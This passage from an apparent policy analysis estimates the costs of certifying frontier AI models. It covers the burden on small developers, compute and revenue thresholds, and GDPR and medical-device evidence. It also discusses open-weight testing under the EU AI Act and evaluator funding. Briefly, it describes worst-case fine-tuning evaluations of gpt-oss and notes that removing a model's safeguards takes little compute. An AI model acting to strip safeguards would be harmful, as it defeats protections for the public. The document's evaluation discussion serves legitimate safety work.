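Small developers would pay a larger share of their revenue than large ones under any rule that covers both, because most of the cost of an audit does not grow with sales. Large developers would still pay more in total. Laws for frontier developers avoid much of the problem by exempting companies below a threshold, which leaves the heaviest relative burden on companies just above it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover vendors of every size, so small firms are more exposed there.

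A $500,000 audit would take 0.001% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year, and 5% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. If the smaller company normally kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, the audit would halve that profit.

Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* simulated a start-up whose fixed compliance costs rose by 200%. The start-up's operating margin fell from 13% to −7%, while a large technology company's margin barely changed. The 20-point fall means the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on these costs. That is a high starting share, and the result depends heavily on it.

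The article also describes a real company, PerceptIn, which makes self-driving vehicles. PerceptIn budgeted 20 days of staff time and $10,000 to answer a European city's questions about risk, but spent 400 days and $200,000, and its research team had to do much of the work. The article puts PerceptIn's average compliance cost at $344,000 per project, 2.3 times what it spent on research and development. That average is less persuasive, because the writers were describing their own experience at the company and counted a $500,000 promotional effort in Japan as a compliance cost.

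### A calculation from 2023

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, is still the most detailed attempt to compare the burden on developers of different sizes. It came out in December 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act. It estimated the cost of the European Parliament's proposal for general-purpose models, the strictest then under discussion. The final Act has no certification step for these models, so the figures estimate the cost of a rule that never took effect.

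The table compares two amounts of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, so the right-hand column was a projection.

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
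| **Total compliance cost** | **€823,662** | **€1,414,243** |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| **Compliance as a share of investment** | **1.34%** | **0.07%** |

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months. Three would be legal and operations staff paid €200,000 a year, and two would be specialists paid €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job posting. It assumed the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute.

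It assumed that external evaluation would require ten days of expert time a month at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and help from the developer's staff. A 10^24 model would need one month of evaluation and have a 10% chance of failing and needing a second round. A 10^26 model would need three months and have a 90% chance of failing the first time.

The €360,000 for paperwork is the sum of €330,000 for a quality management system and €30,000 for technical documents. This counts some work twice, because the €330,000 already included documentation for one product. It also assigns the cost of a company-wide system to a single model.

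The share falls so far because investment rises 33-fold between the two columns while the compliance cost rises 1.7-fold. The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended binding rules that would start at 10^24 FLOP and be stricter than those the negotiators were considering. Low estimates therefore supported its recommendation, but several of its assumptions, such as paying San Francisco salaries, raised its estimates.

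The Future Society's price for external evaluation now looks low. At the exchange rate it used, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost €925,000. Substituting that figure raises compliance costs to 2.6% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.10% of the investment in the larger one. A $5 million AAL-3 review would raise the shares to 8.1% and 0.28%. The costs remain minor for the largest developers, but an AAL-2 audit increases the smaller model's share from 19 times the larger one's to 27 times.

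A more serious weakness is that the "small" developer in this calculation is quite large. The Future Society assumed that every developer spent €41 million on staff, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, and bought its own chips. Staff costs make up 68% of the investment in the 10^24 model.

A start-up could rent the chips instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40% of full speed, a training run of 10^24 operations would take about 2.2 million chip-hours. If an hour cost €2 and the start-up spent €3 million on staff (both invented figures), it would invest about €7.4 million. The original compliance cost would then be 10% of the total, and the version with an AAL-2 audit 18%. A real start-up would probably find cheaper staff for the compliance work, but the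 cost would still be considerable.

### Exempting small developers

Governments can avoid charging small start-ups by setting a threshold for revenue, training compute or capability. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for compulsory testing would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

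Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose an annual audit and the preparation for it cost $2 million, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The company would need another $10 million in revenue to recover the cost. If the threshold were $500 million and the company expected revenue between $500 million and $510 million, it would make more money by postponing a contract to stay below the threshold. This range is narrow, so the distortion from an audit is probably minor, but a compulsory wait before release would widen the range.

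Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a start-up funded by investors could train a frontier model before it had any customers. The research-spending test in Anthropic's proposal would cover a rich start-up like this, but not a poorer one that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best initial filter available. It tends to increase with a model's capabilities, a developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also increases with the developer's budget, so a compute threshold mostly exempts companies that would struggle to pay. However, the threshold could also exempt some dangerous models and cover some fairly harmless ones.

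Compute thresholds can misclassify models partly because developers can improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, improve it afterwards, and match one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. The model's total training compute would still be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

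Thresholds also become outdated in two ways. As chip prices fall, smaller firms can afford training runs above the threshold. The Future Society put the chips for a 10^25 run at €135 million. If their price halved every two years (an invented rate), they would cost about €34 million after four years, and a regulator might want to raise the threshold to exempt the new entrants. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and a regulator can't do both with a single number.

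A capability threshold would avoid this conflict, because it would apply to any model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon. But a developer would have to test its model to know whether the rule applied. If the test resembled an AAL-1 audit, the developer might spend $300,000 to $600,000 to learn that it didn't need an audit. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then using capability tests to decide what the developer must do. That would spare most small firms the cost of the test, but it would miss dangerous models trained with little compute.

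### What happened to small firms under other rules

Economists have studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected firms of different sizes in much more detail than anyone has studied the effects of AI rules. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and applies to nearly every company that handles Europeans' personal data. It is only an analogy for AI certification, because most of its duties do not involve a certificate.

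*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared tens of thousands of EU firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American firms. The researchers inferred from the change in the mix of storage and computing that data had become 22.4% more expensive on average, with increases of 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest.

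Small firms therefore faced about twice the increase, but the expense that rose was small, so total production costs grew by 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry. The study leaves out fixed costs, such as a one-off legal bill. These are proportionally larger for small firms, so the true gap is probably wider.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, examined the accounts of 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. Technology companies that were more exposed to European consumers made 2.1% less profit after the GDPR took effect, while their sales did not change. Small firms did no worse than large ones when the researchers measured size by sales, but they did worse when size was measured by employees or assets. The sample contained too few small firms to settle the question, and Frey and Presidente urge caution.

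These estimates can also change substantially as researchers refine them. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8% fall in profits across all industries and almost double that for small technology companies. The published version found no significant effect across all industries.

Johnson (2023) reports in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that most other studies agree with Demirer and colleagues. In British sectors that the data protection regulator watched more closely, 12% fewer firms entered the market and 13% more left. In a survey of German companies, however, larger firms seemed more likely to report that data protection had affected their innovation, for better or worse. Johnson warns that researchers struggled to find companies the GDPR hadn't affected, and that many firms did not comply at first. A small firm that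 ignored the law would have appeared to face very little cost from it.

Research on American regulation as a whole suggests that mid-sized firms, rather than small ones, spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) used data on occupations to estimate how much of each employer's wage bill paid for compliance work, and found an average of 1.34%. In the later published version, the share peaked in firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The largest firms therefore spent a share about 25% higher than the smallest did.

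One plausible explanation is that many rules exempt the smallest firms, while the largest spread their fixed costs over more workers. The estimates also leave out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, which small firms may rely on more. But outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys cited in a Cato Institute research brief on the same work.

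Medical device regulation in the United States is a closer comparison because it is tiered. The Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes and requires simple registration for most Class I devices and clinical evidence for most Class III devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the agency moved a type of device to a lower class. After a move from Class III to Class II, the number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%. After a move from Class II to Class I, it rose by 72%, while established device makers were no more likely to enter the market for those devices. Smaller and less experienced firms increased their innovation the most.

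The absolute numbers behind the 600% are small. Fiedler noted in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that the flow of new devices after a move to Class II rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, and that about 30% came from new entrants, which is less than one extra device a year. Bringing a device to market also cost much more than an AI audit. In one survey of mostly early-stage firms, it cost an average of $24 million through the Class II route and $75 million through Class III.

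Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries and other adverse events after either change, and a decrease after moves to Class I. Moving to Class I took away a legal defence, which gave companies more reason to fear lawsuits. The safety gains were concentrated among larger firms, probably because a small firm can escape a large claim by going bankrupt. If AI followed the same pattern, liability would be a weak substitute for certification at the small companies that thresholds exempt. The devices in the study were also established types with well-understood faults, unlike frontier models.

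### Who pays in the end

Suppose two companies sell CV-screening software for €10,000 a year, and each has to buy a €100,000 audit. The audit costs €20 per customer for the company with 5,000 customers and €2,000 per customer for the company with 50. The smaller company cannot add €2,000 to its price without losing business to the larger one, so its owners pay for the audit themselves. If they close the company, customers will pay through the larger company's higher prices.

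The device study partly supports this account. Rogers found that prices of outpatient procedures using the affected devices fell by 32% after the devices moved to Class I. These devices were fairly generic, and more companies entered the market. But Fiedler reported that prices changed little after devices moved from Class III to Class II, even though more companies entered then too. Lighter rules seem to help customers most when products are similar enough to compete on price.

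Business customers may also have paid part of the cost of the GDPR. Frey and Presidente found that companies outside the EU that depended more on imports of European information technology made 2.2% less profit after the law took effect. They interpret this as a sign that European technology firms passed on their costs.

Technology companies' profits fell while their sales were unchanged, which suggests that owners bore much of the cost, at least initially. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. A start-up may not be able to absorb the cost for that long. One that had raised $2 million from investors and had to spend $500,000 on an audit before its first sale would lose a quarter of its money for building the product. Investors may respond by funding fewer companies. According to Johnson, the number of venture capital deals for EU technology companies fell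 by 26% after the GDPR took effect, with early-stage companies among the most affected.

The evidence that workers bore the cost is weaker. Frey and Presidente found that wage bills rose at the more exposed companies, which had to hire people to handle data protection. Some employees could still be worse off if a company hires a compliance officer instead of another engineer, but the study could not show that.

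Small companies that build products on a frontier developer's model would hardly notice the audit fee. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue passed on the whole cost of a $5 million review, its prices would rise by 0.01%. A start-up that spent $1 million a year on access to the model would pay $100 more a year. A delay in certifying a new model would affect the start-up more, because it would have to wait for the model too.

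These companies might even save money. The Parliament's 2023 proposal would have required model developers to supply documentation that helped companies building on their models meet their own obligations. A small vendor could then rely on the developer's tests instead of repeating them. The saving would disappear if every modified version of a model needed its own certificate. Heim and Koessler advise against recalculating training compute after each round of fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning is frequent and small companies using someone else's model do much of it.

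### Would certification entrench the largest developers?

Critics of certification suspect that large developers want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. Some large developers are indeed asking for rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wants compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it specified preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws, much more fully than thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Large developers could therefore get relief from state rules before anyone decides which small ones to exempt.

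A large developer's support for a rule does not show that the rule would help it, because the effect depends on whom the rule covers. Anthropic's (2026) proposal would exempt nearly every start-up. A developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on a $5 million AAL-3 review. That is 100 times the share that a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend, but the expense is unlikely to decide who can compete. The Future Society estimated that building GPT-4 took an investment of €457 million, so the cost of computing and staff already keeps most companies out. *Certified Safe* similarly predicts that approval will cover only a small pool of models because training them costs so much.

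The critics have a better argument about delay. If a challenger builds a better model than the market leader's and has to wait 60 days to release it, the leader keeps its customers during the wait. The leader would also have to wait to release new models, but it could keep selling its older ones. A shortage of evaluators could make this worse, because a large developer could sign a contract for several years of continuous review, while a newcomer might have to join a queue.

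Certification could also help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust a company they have never heard of. Rogers notes that supporters of device approval make this argument, although the study's own results mostly go against it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy & Market Concentration*, found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the GDPR took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated. The number of suppliers returned to its earlier level within a few months, while regulators were doing little to enforce the law in that industry. A certificate might have reassured websites that were worried about the law that they could use smaller suppliers, provided those suppliers could afford one.

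The entrenchment argument is stronger for ordinary high-risk products in the EU, where companies have to comply regardless of revenue. At the costs forecast in 2021, a 100-person company with €10 million in revenue and no quality system would spend 1.2% to 2.2% of that revenue on its first self-declaration, or up to 3.3% with outside assessment, before any discounts or subsidies. A competitor with €1 billion in revenue would spend at most 0.03%, even if it also had to build a quality system from scratch.

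Among frontier developers, challengers just above the threshold have the best grounds for complaint. They would pay for the same audit as the market leader from a much smaller budget, while start-ups below it would pay nothing. A legislature could reduce this burden by adding requirements in steps. For example, the law could require an AAL-1 audit at $500 million in revenue, which would cost a new entrant at most 0.12% of its revenue, and require continuous review only at $5 billion, when a $5 million bill would be 0.1%. But a challenger's model would then get a less thorough audit than the leader's, even though it may be just as dangerous.

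## What would certification cost developers who release open weights?

An open-weight model would probably cost more to test before release than a closed model of similar ability, because the tests have to cover what it could do after other people modify it. When OpenAI assessed its gpt-oss models in 2025, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, which is more than the $300,000–600,000 forecast for a whole AAL-1 audit. Later checks are cheaper, since anyone can examine the weights without the developer's permission. EU law exempts many open releases from some of the paperwork, but not the models it classifies as most dangerous.

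### Why open weights change the cost

A company that sells access to a model can pay for a certificate out of its sales. A cloud provider that gives a model's weights away may still earn money by hosting it, but a university or a group of volunteers may earn nothing. Developers with no revenue can't raise prices to cover the certificate, so they must pay from grants or not release the model. Delay costs them less than it would cost a commercial developer, because a 60-day wait doesn't defer any revenue.

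Release is also irreversible. If an evaluator finds a fault in a closed model, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded open weights, the developer can't take them back or see how they're used. An AAL-3 evaluator could still review the developer's own research continuously, but couldn't review the downloaded copies. Most of the useful testing therefore has to happen before release.

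Tests of open-weight models also have to cover more, because further training can remove a model's safeguards or strengthen a dangerous skill. A test of the published version may therefore reveal little about the version an attacker would use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the same point and recommends testing a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could make.

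### The extra work on gpt-oss

Before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers made and tested versions of the larger one that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. An evaluator would need a similar budget to match that attacker. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, contributed four more biology tests. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

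METR and other outside reviewers examined the method before OpenAI finished the work. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight adopted and one partly addressed. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. Five people working on them for all 14 days would have cost $140,000 at the invented rate of $2,000 per person per day used earlier, so computing was probably the larger expense.

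This was much less than an audit. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not share its exact thresholds for "High" capability, and an evaluator can't certify that a model is below a threshold it hasn't seen.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's assumed budget. METR noted that the assessment left out better-funded groups that might modify the model, such as a biology start-up that retrains it extensively and then publishes its own version. A fixed budget also buys more computing power as chips get cheaper, so a certificate for an open-weight model can go out of date even if nobody changes the published weights.

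OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models, and on most biology tests at least one of those models scored about as well. A regulator could save money by approving any model that adds little to what is already available. But a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could then be approved without anyone assessing how much the danger had grown in total.

### What open weights make cheaper

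Evaluating a closed model takes a lot of negotiation. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed special access from OpenAI, including to a version without safeguards. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. When weights are published, an independent team can repeat a test or invent a new one at any time, although it has to pay for its own computing.

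Most of that saving comes after release, so open weights make second opinions cheaper but may not lower the cost of the first certificate. METR's gpt-oss review also involved a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval, because the reviewers had to see unpublished work. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

Open weights give an evaluator only part of the evidence needed for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's hardware and governance as well as its models, partly because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The evaluator would still have to read internal records and interview staff.

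On the other hand, a developer that has published its weights no longer runs the risk that an evaluator will leak them. In the earlier example with invented numbers, that risk cost $5 million a year.

Many users can share one certificate. If 1,000 companies build on a model that had a $600,000 audit, the audit costs $600 per company. A company could compare the hash of its download with the one on the certificate to confirm that it has the tested version. Fine-tuning would change the hash, so the saving depends on how much modification the certificate allows.

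### Which EU duties open-source models escape

The EU AI Act has no certification step for general-purpose models, but it does impose duties on their providers. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 53* and *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
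|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Does not apply | Required |

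To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may still sell optional support. The European Commission (2025) rules out licences that allow only research, or that require extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. A provider can therefore offer a model as a free download and still have all of the first five duties in the table.

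The exemption also saves developers little money. The Future Society's 2023 estimate included €30,000 for technical documents, so a developer might save roughly that amount per model, plus the cost of a representative.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. The exemption covers duties to provide information, much of which an open release already provides. Openness does not make a dangerous model safe, and under the European Commission's *Recital 104* it is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model. A developer also cannot avoid the systemic-risk label by pointing to its safeguards.

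The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August and says they included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies on other people's computers.

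### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guideline, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

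A new provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission considers that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties in the right-hand column. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

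The one-third rule is easy to apply and exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". But Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing safeguards takes very little compute, so the most dangerous modifications fall far below the threshold.

### A university lab fine-tunes a large model

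Suppose a European university lab fine-tunes an open model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It rents 64 A100 chips for two weeks at €2 an hour each, which costs about €43,000. At 40% of full speed, the chips perform about 10^22 operations, or 0.03% of the original training compute. To pass the threshold of one third of the original compute, the lab would need more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about €44 million. The inputs are invented, apart from the speed of the chips.

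| What the lab does with the model | Main duties under the AI Act | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for the lab's own research | None as a model provider | None |
| Publishes the weights | None as a model provider | None, unless the lab chooses to test them |
| Turns it into a free essay-marking tool for schools | Tier 1 duties for a high-risk system, from December 2027 | About €149,000–229,000 |
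| Joins a consortium that retrains it with just over 10^25 FLOP and publishes the result | All duties for a model with systemic risk | About €570,000 for internal evaluation, plus paperwork |

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act generally exempts open-source AI systems, but not high-risk ones. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider. If the lab became a provider this way, as in the third row, it would spend roughly three to five times as much on compliance as on computing. That estimate comes from the 2021 forecast for a 100-person firm with no quality system, so a small lab's costs could be quite different. If a company built the marking tool from the lab's published weights, the company would have the provider's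 duties instead.

The lab should also be careful how it describes its work. Draft guidance from May 2026, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Marking exams is one such use, so if the lab publishes a complete chatbot, clearly stating that it is not for that purpose could save the lab a six-figure sum.

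The €570,000 in the last row follows The Future Society's method for estimating staff costs. It is about 1.3% of the €44 million the consortium would spend on chips, so a modifier that can afford to cross the one-third threshold can probably afford the evaluation too.

### Who could be charged

The original developer can test a model once on behalf of everyone who will use it. It also knows the training data and can still change the model before release. The main objections to requiring the developer to certify the model are that it may earn nothing from the model and may be in another country.

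Charging the people who modify open-weight models would put the cost closer to the change that creates the risk. But many of them are hobbyists, and someone who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to apply for a certificate.

A hosting platform receives every upload, including those from abroad. Under the EU guidelines, however, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the host. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. At a hypothetical $100 per model, checking them all would have cost the platform over $200 million. The platform could spend less by showing whether each file matches a certified version and reserving closer checks for the few most capable models.

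The company that deploys a model usually earns money from it and knows what it is for, so it is reasonable to charge that company for checking a particular use, such as hiring. Charging each deployer for checking whether the model could help make a biological weapon would be wasteful, because hundreds of companies would have to repeat the same test.

### How far should an exemption go?

Supporters of a full exemption argue that open models help research and competition, and that a cost nobody can recover works like a ban. Gomes warns that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes people towards hidden use and foreign suppliers. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is decent evidence that people evade bans, but it doesn't show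 that they would evade certification.

Gomes recommends supervising open models through safeguards in computing hardware, such as chips that keep verifiable records of training runs. These safeguards would shift part of the cost from developers to chip makers and data centres. Older chips without them would remain in use for years.

Exempting models below a capability threshold would protect most small releasers. The EU uses training compute as a proxy for capability. For open weights, the threshold should apply to the most capable version a realistic attacker could make, and that version's capability is expensive to measure.

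The argument for equal treatment is that an attack does the same damage whether the attacker paid for the model or downloaded it free. A broad exemption would also encourage commercial developers to publish weights just to avoid an audit. But the same tests would leave closed models safer, because their developers can correct mistakes after release. To make open models equally safe, the regulator would have to test them more strictly, which would cost more.

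Publicly funded testing suits open models because everyone benefits from the results and the developer has no easy way to charge for them. The European Commission has already invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. But public funding would not remove the delay from certification or the chance that a model fails.

Public funding would also go to some developers who don't need help. The Future Society estimated that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost €135 million, so a company that buys them can afford a $600,000 audit, and probably $1 million of computing to test modified versions. It is probably best to exempt models below the threshold, charge companies whose models are above it, and use public funds for the few non-commercial projects that large. Public funds would also be useful for models whose developers a regulator can't force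 to pay.

### Models from developers abroad

Several of the leading open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that European companies are increasingly adopting their models. By August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, but the leading Chinese model developers had not. The code is voluntary and covers labelling, so this doesn't show that they would refuse a safety test.

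The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a fine is a much stronger threat to a company with customers in Europe than to one that only uploads files. An open-source developer based outside the EU does not need an EU representative unless its model poses systemic risk, so regulators may have nobody local to contact.

A foreign developer can also shift its duties to European companies by clearly excluding the EU market. The first company that builds the model into a product there then becomes the model's provider, and would have to summarise training data it had never seen. It probably couldn't claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in Europe is not free and open under the Act.

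China may do some checking of open-weight models itself. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a safety framework the Chinese internet regulator published in September extends oversight to open-source models. Foreign regulators would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

Competitors also do some of the checking. OpenAI ran its biology tests on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, at its own expense. It did not give them the extra training it had given gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with these models. SecureBio did not test the Alibaba and Moonshot models, which came out after it had finished its analysis.

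If an open-weight model isn't certified, the companies that use it have to check it themselves or accept the risk. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that authorities worry companies are unknowingly taking on significant risks. Large users could afford a proper test. According to Huxiu, the company Lindy cut its cost of running AI by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model. A company that saved the same share of a $1 million annual bill could pay $600,000 for a test and still be $350,000 better off in the first year. A company with a $20,000 bill would save only $19,000, too little to pay for the test.

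A public test would spare companies from each checking the same model. If 200 companies each spent $20,000 (an invented figure) on those checks, they would spend $4 million, nearly seven times the highest forecast for an AAL-1 audit. But the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the developer refused to cooperate, even a large unit could test only the weights, without seeing the training records or interviewing the people who made the model.

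## Who should pay the evaluators?

Large developers can easily afford evaluations, but they probably should not choose the evaluator or pay it directly. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in India, where pollution auditors reported much more honestly once researchers assigned them to factories and paid them from a central fund. Frontier AI has no such system yet. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, while METR refuses money from AI companies and depends mainly on donors.

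The entries in this table are judgements based on the earlier assumption that a fixed fee falls mainly on a company's owners unless it drives some sellers out of the market.

| Who pays | Who bears most of the cost | What the evaluator is tempted to do | Is the money enough, and steady? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, to an evaluator it chooses | The developer's owners | Go easy on the client to keep the contract | Ample for large developers, but the client can end it |
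| The developer, to an evaluator assigned to it | The developer's owners | Do as little as the fixed fee allows | Steady if the law requires audits and the fee covers the work |
| An industry pool | Owners of all the contributing companies | Avoid findings that upset the whole industry | Ample, but voluntary members can leave |
| Insurers | Policyholders, through premiums | Ignore harms the policy does not cover | Probably too little for catastrophic risks |
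| Government | Taxpayers | Avoid embarrassing the government of the day | Could be ample, but depends on each budget |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Please donors, and developers that control access | Enough for a few evaluators while donors stay interested |

### The developer hires its own evaluator

Suppose an evaluator makes $120,000 in profit on each annual audit and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. Reporting a serious fault could cost it $600,000. If a false report had a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million to remove the financial incentive to lie. These figures are invented, and an evaluator with a reputation to protect would have more to lose, but the example shows why a small fine does little to deter false reports that are unlikely to be discovered.

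Careless evaluators can also charge less. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would keep them from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such a market. But according to NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), members of the public raised a similar concern in the US government's consultation on AI accountability. They worried that companies could capture the auditors they hire.

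The largest current example began on 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team working inside Anthropic. The team will attack models to find faults, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

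That averages $200 million a year from each company, 40 times the cost of a $5 million AAL-3 review. The companies described an investment in capacity, which could include training staff and building tools for other clients, so the figure can't be read as the price of a review. It is also an expectation, not a contract. Still, it shows that a frontier developer can find far more money for evaluation than the published price estimates would require.

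*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will fund the work directly but says pooled or government money would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc reported that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, Accenture agreed to train 30,000 consultants to help companies adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said that Accenture would also bring Claude into its innovation hubs, where clients test AI products, and that the two companies would jointly fund a separate Claude Center of Excellence. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership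 with OpenAI a few days earlier, so it depends less on any one developer, but it still profits when companies adopt AI.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may well pass that test. It appears to fail the one in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that a group of twelve research organisations published on the day of the Accenture announcement. The letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

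### What changed when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and could strike off an auditor for a false report. No audit firm could examine the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples.

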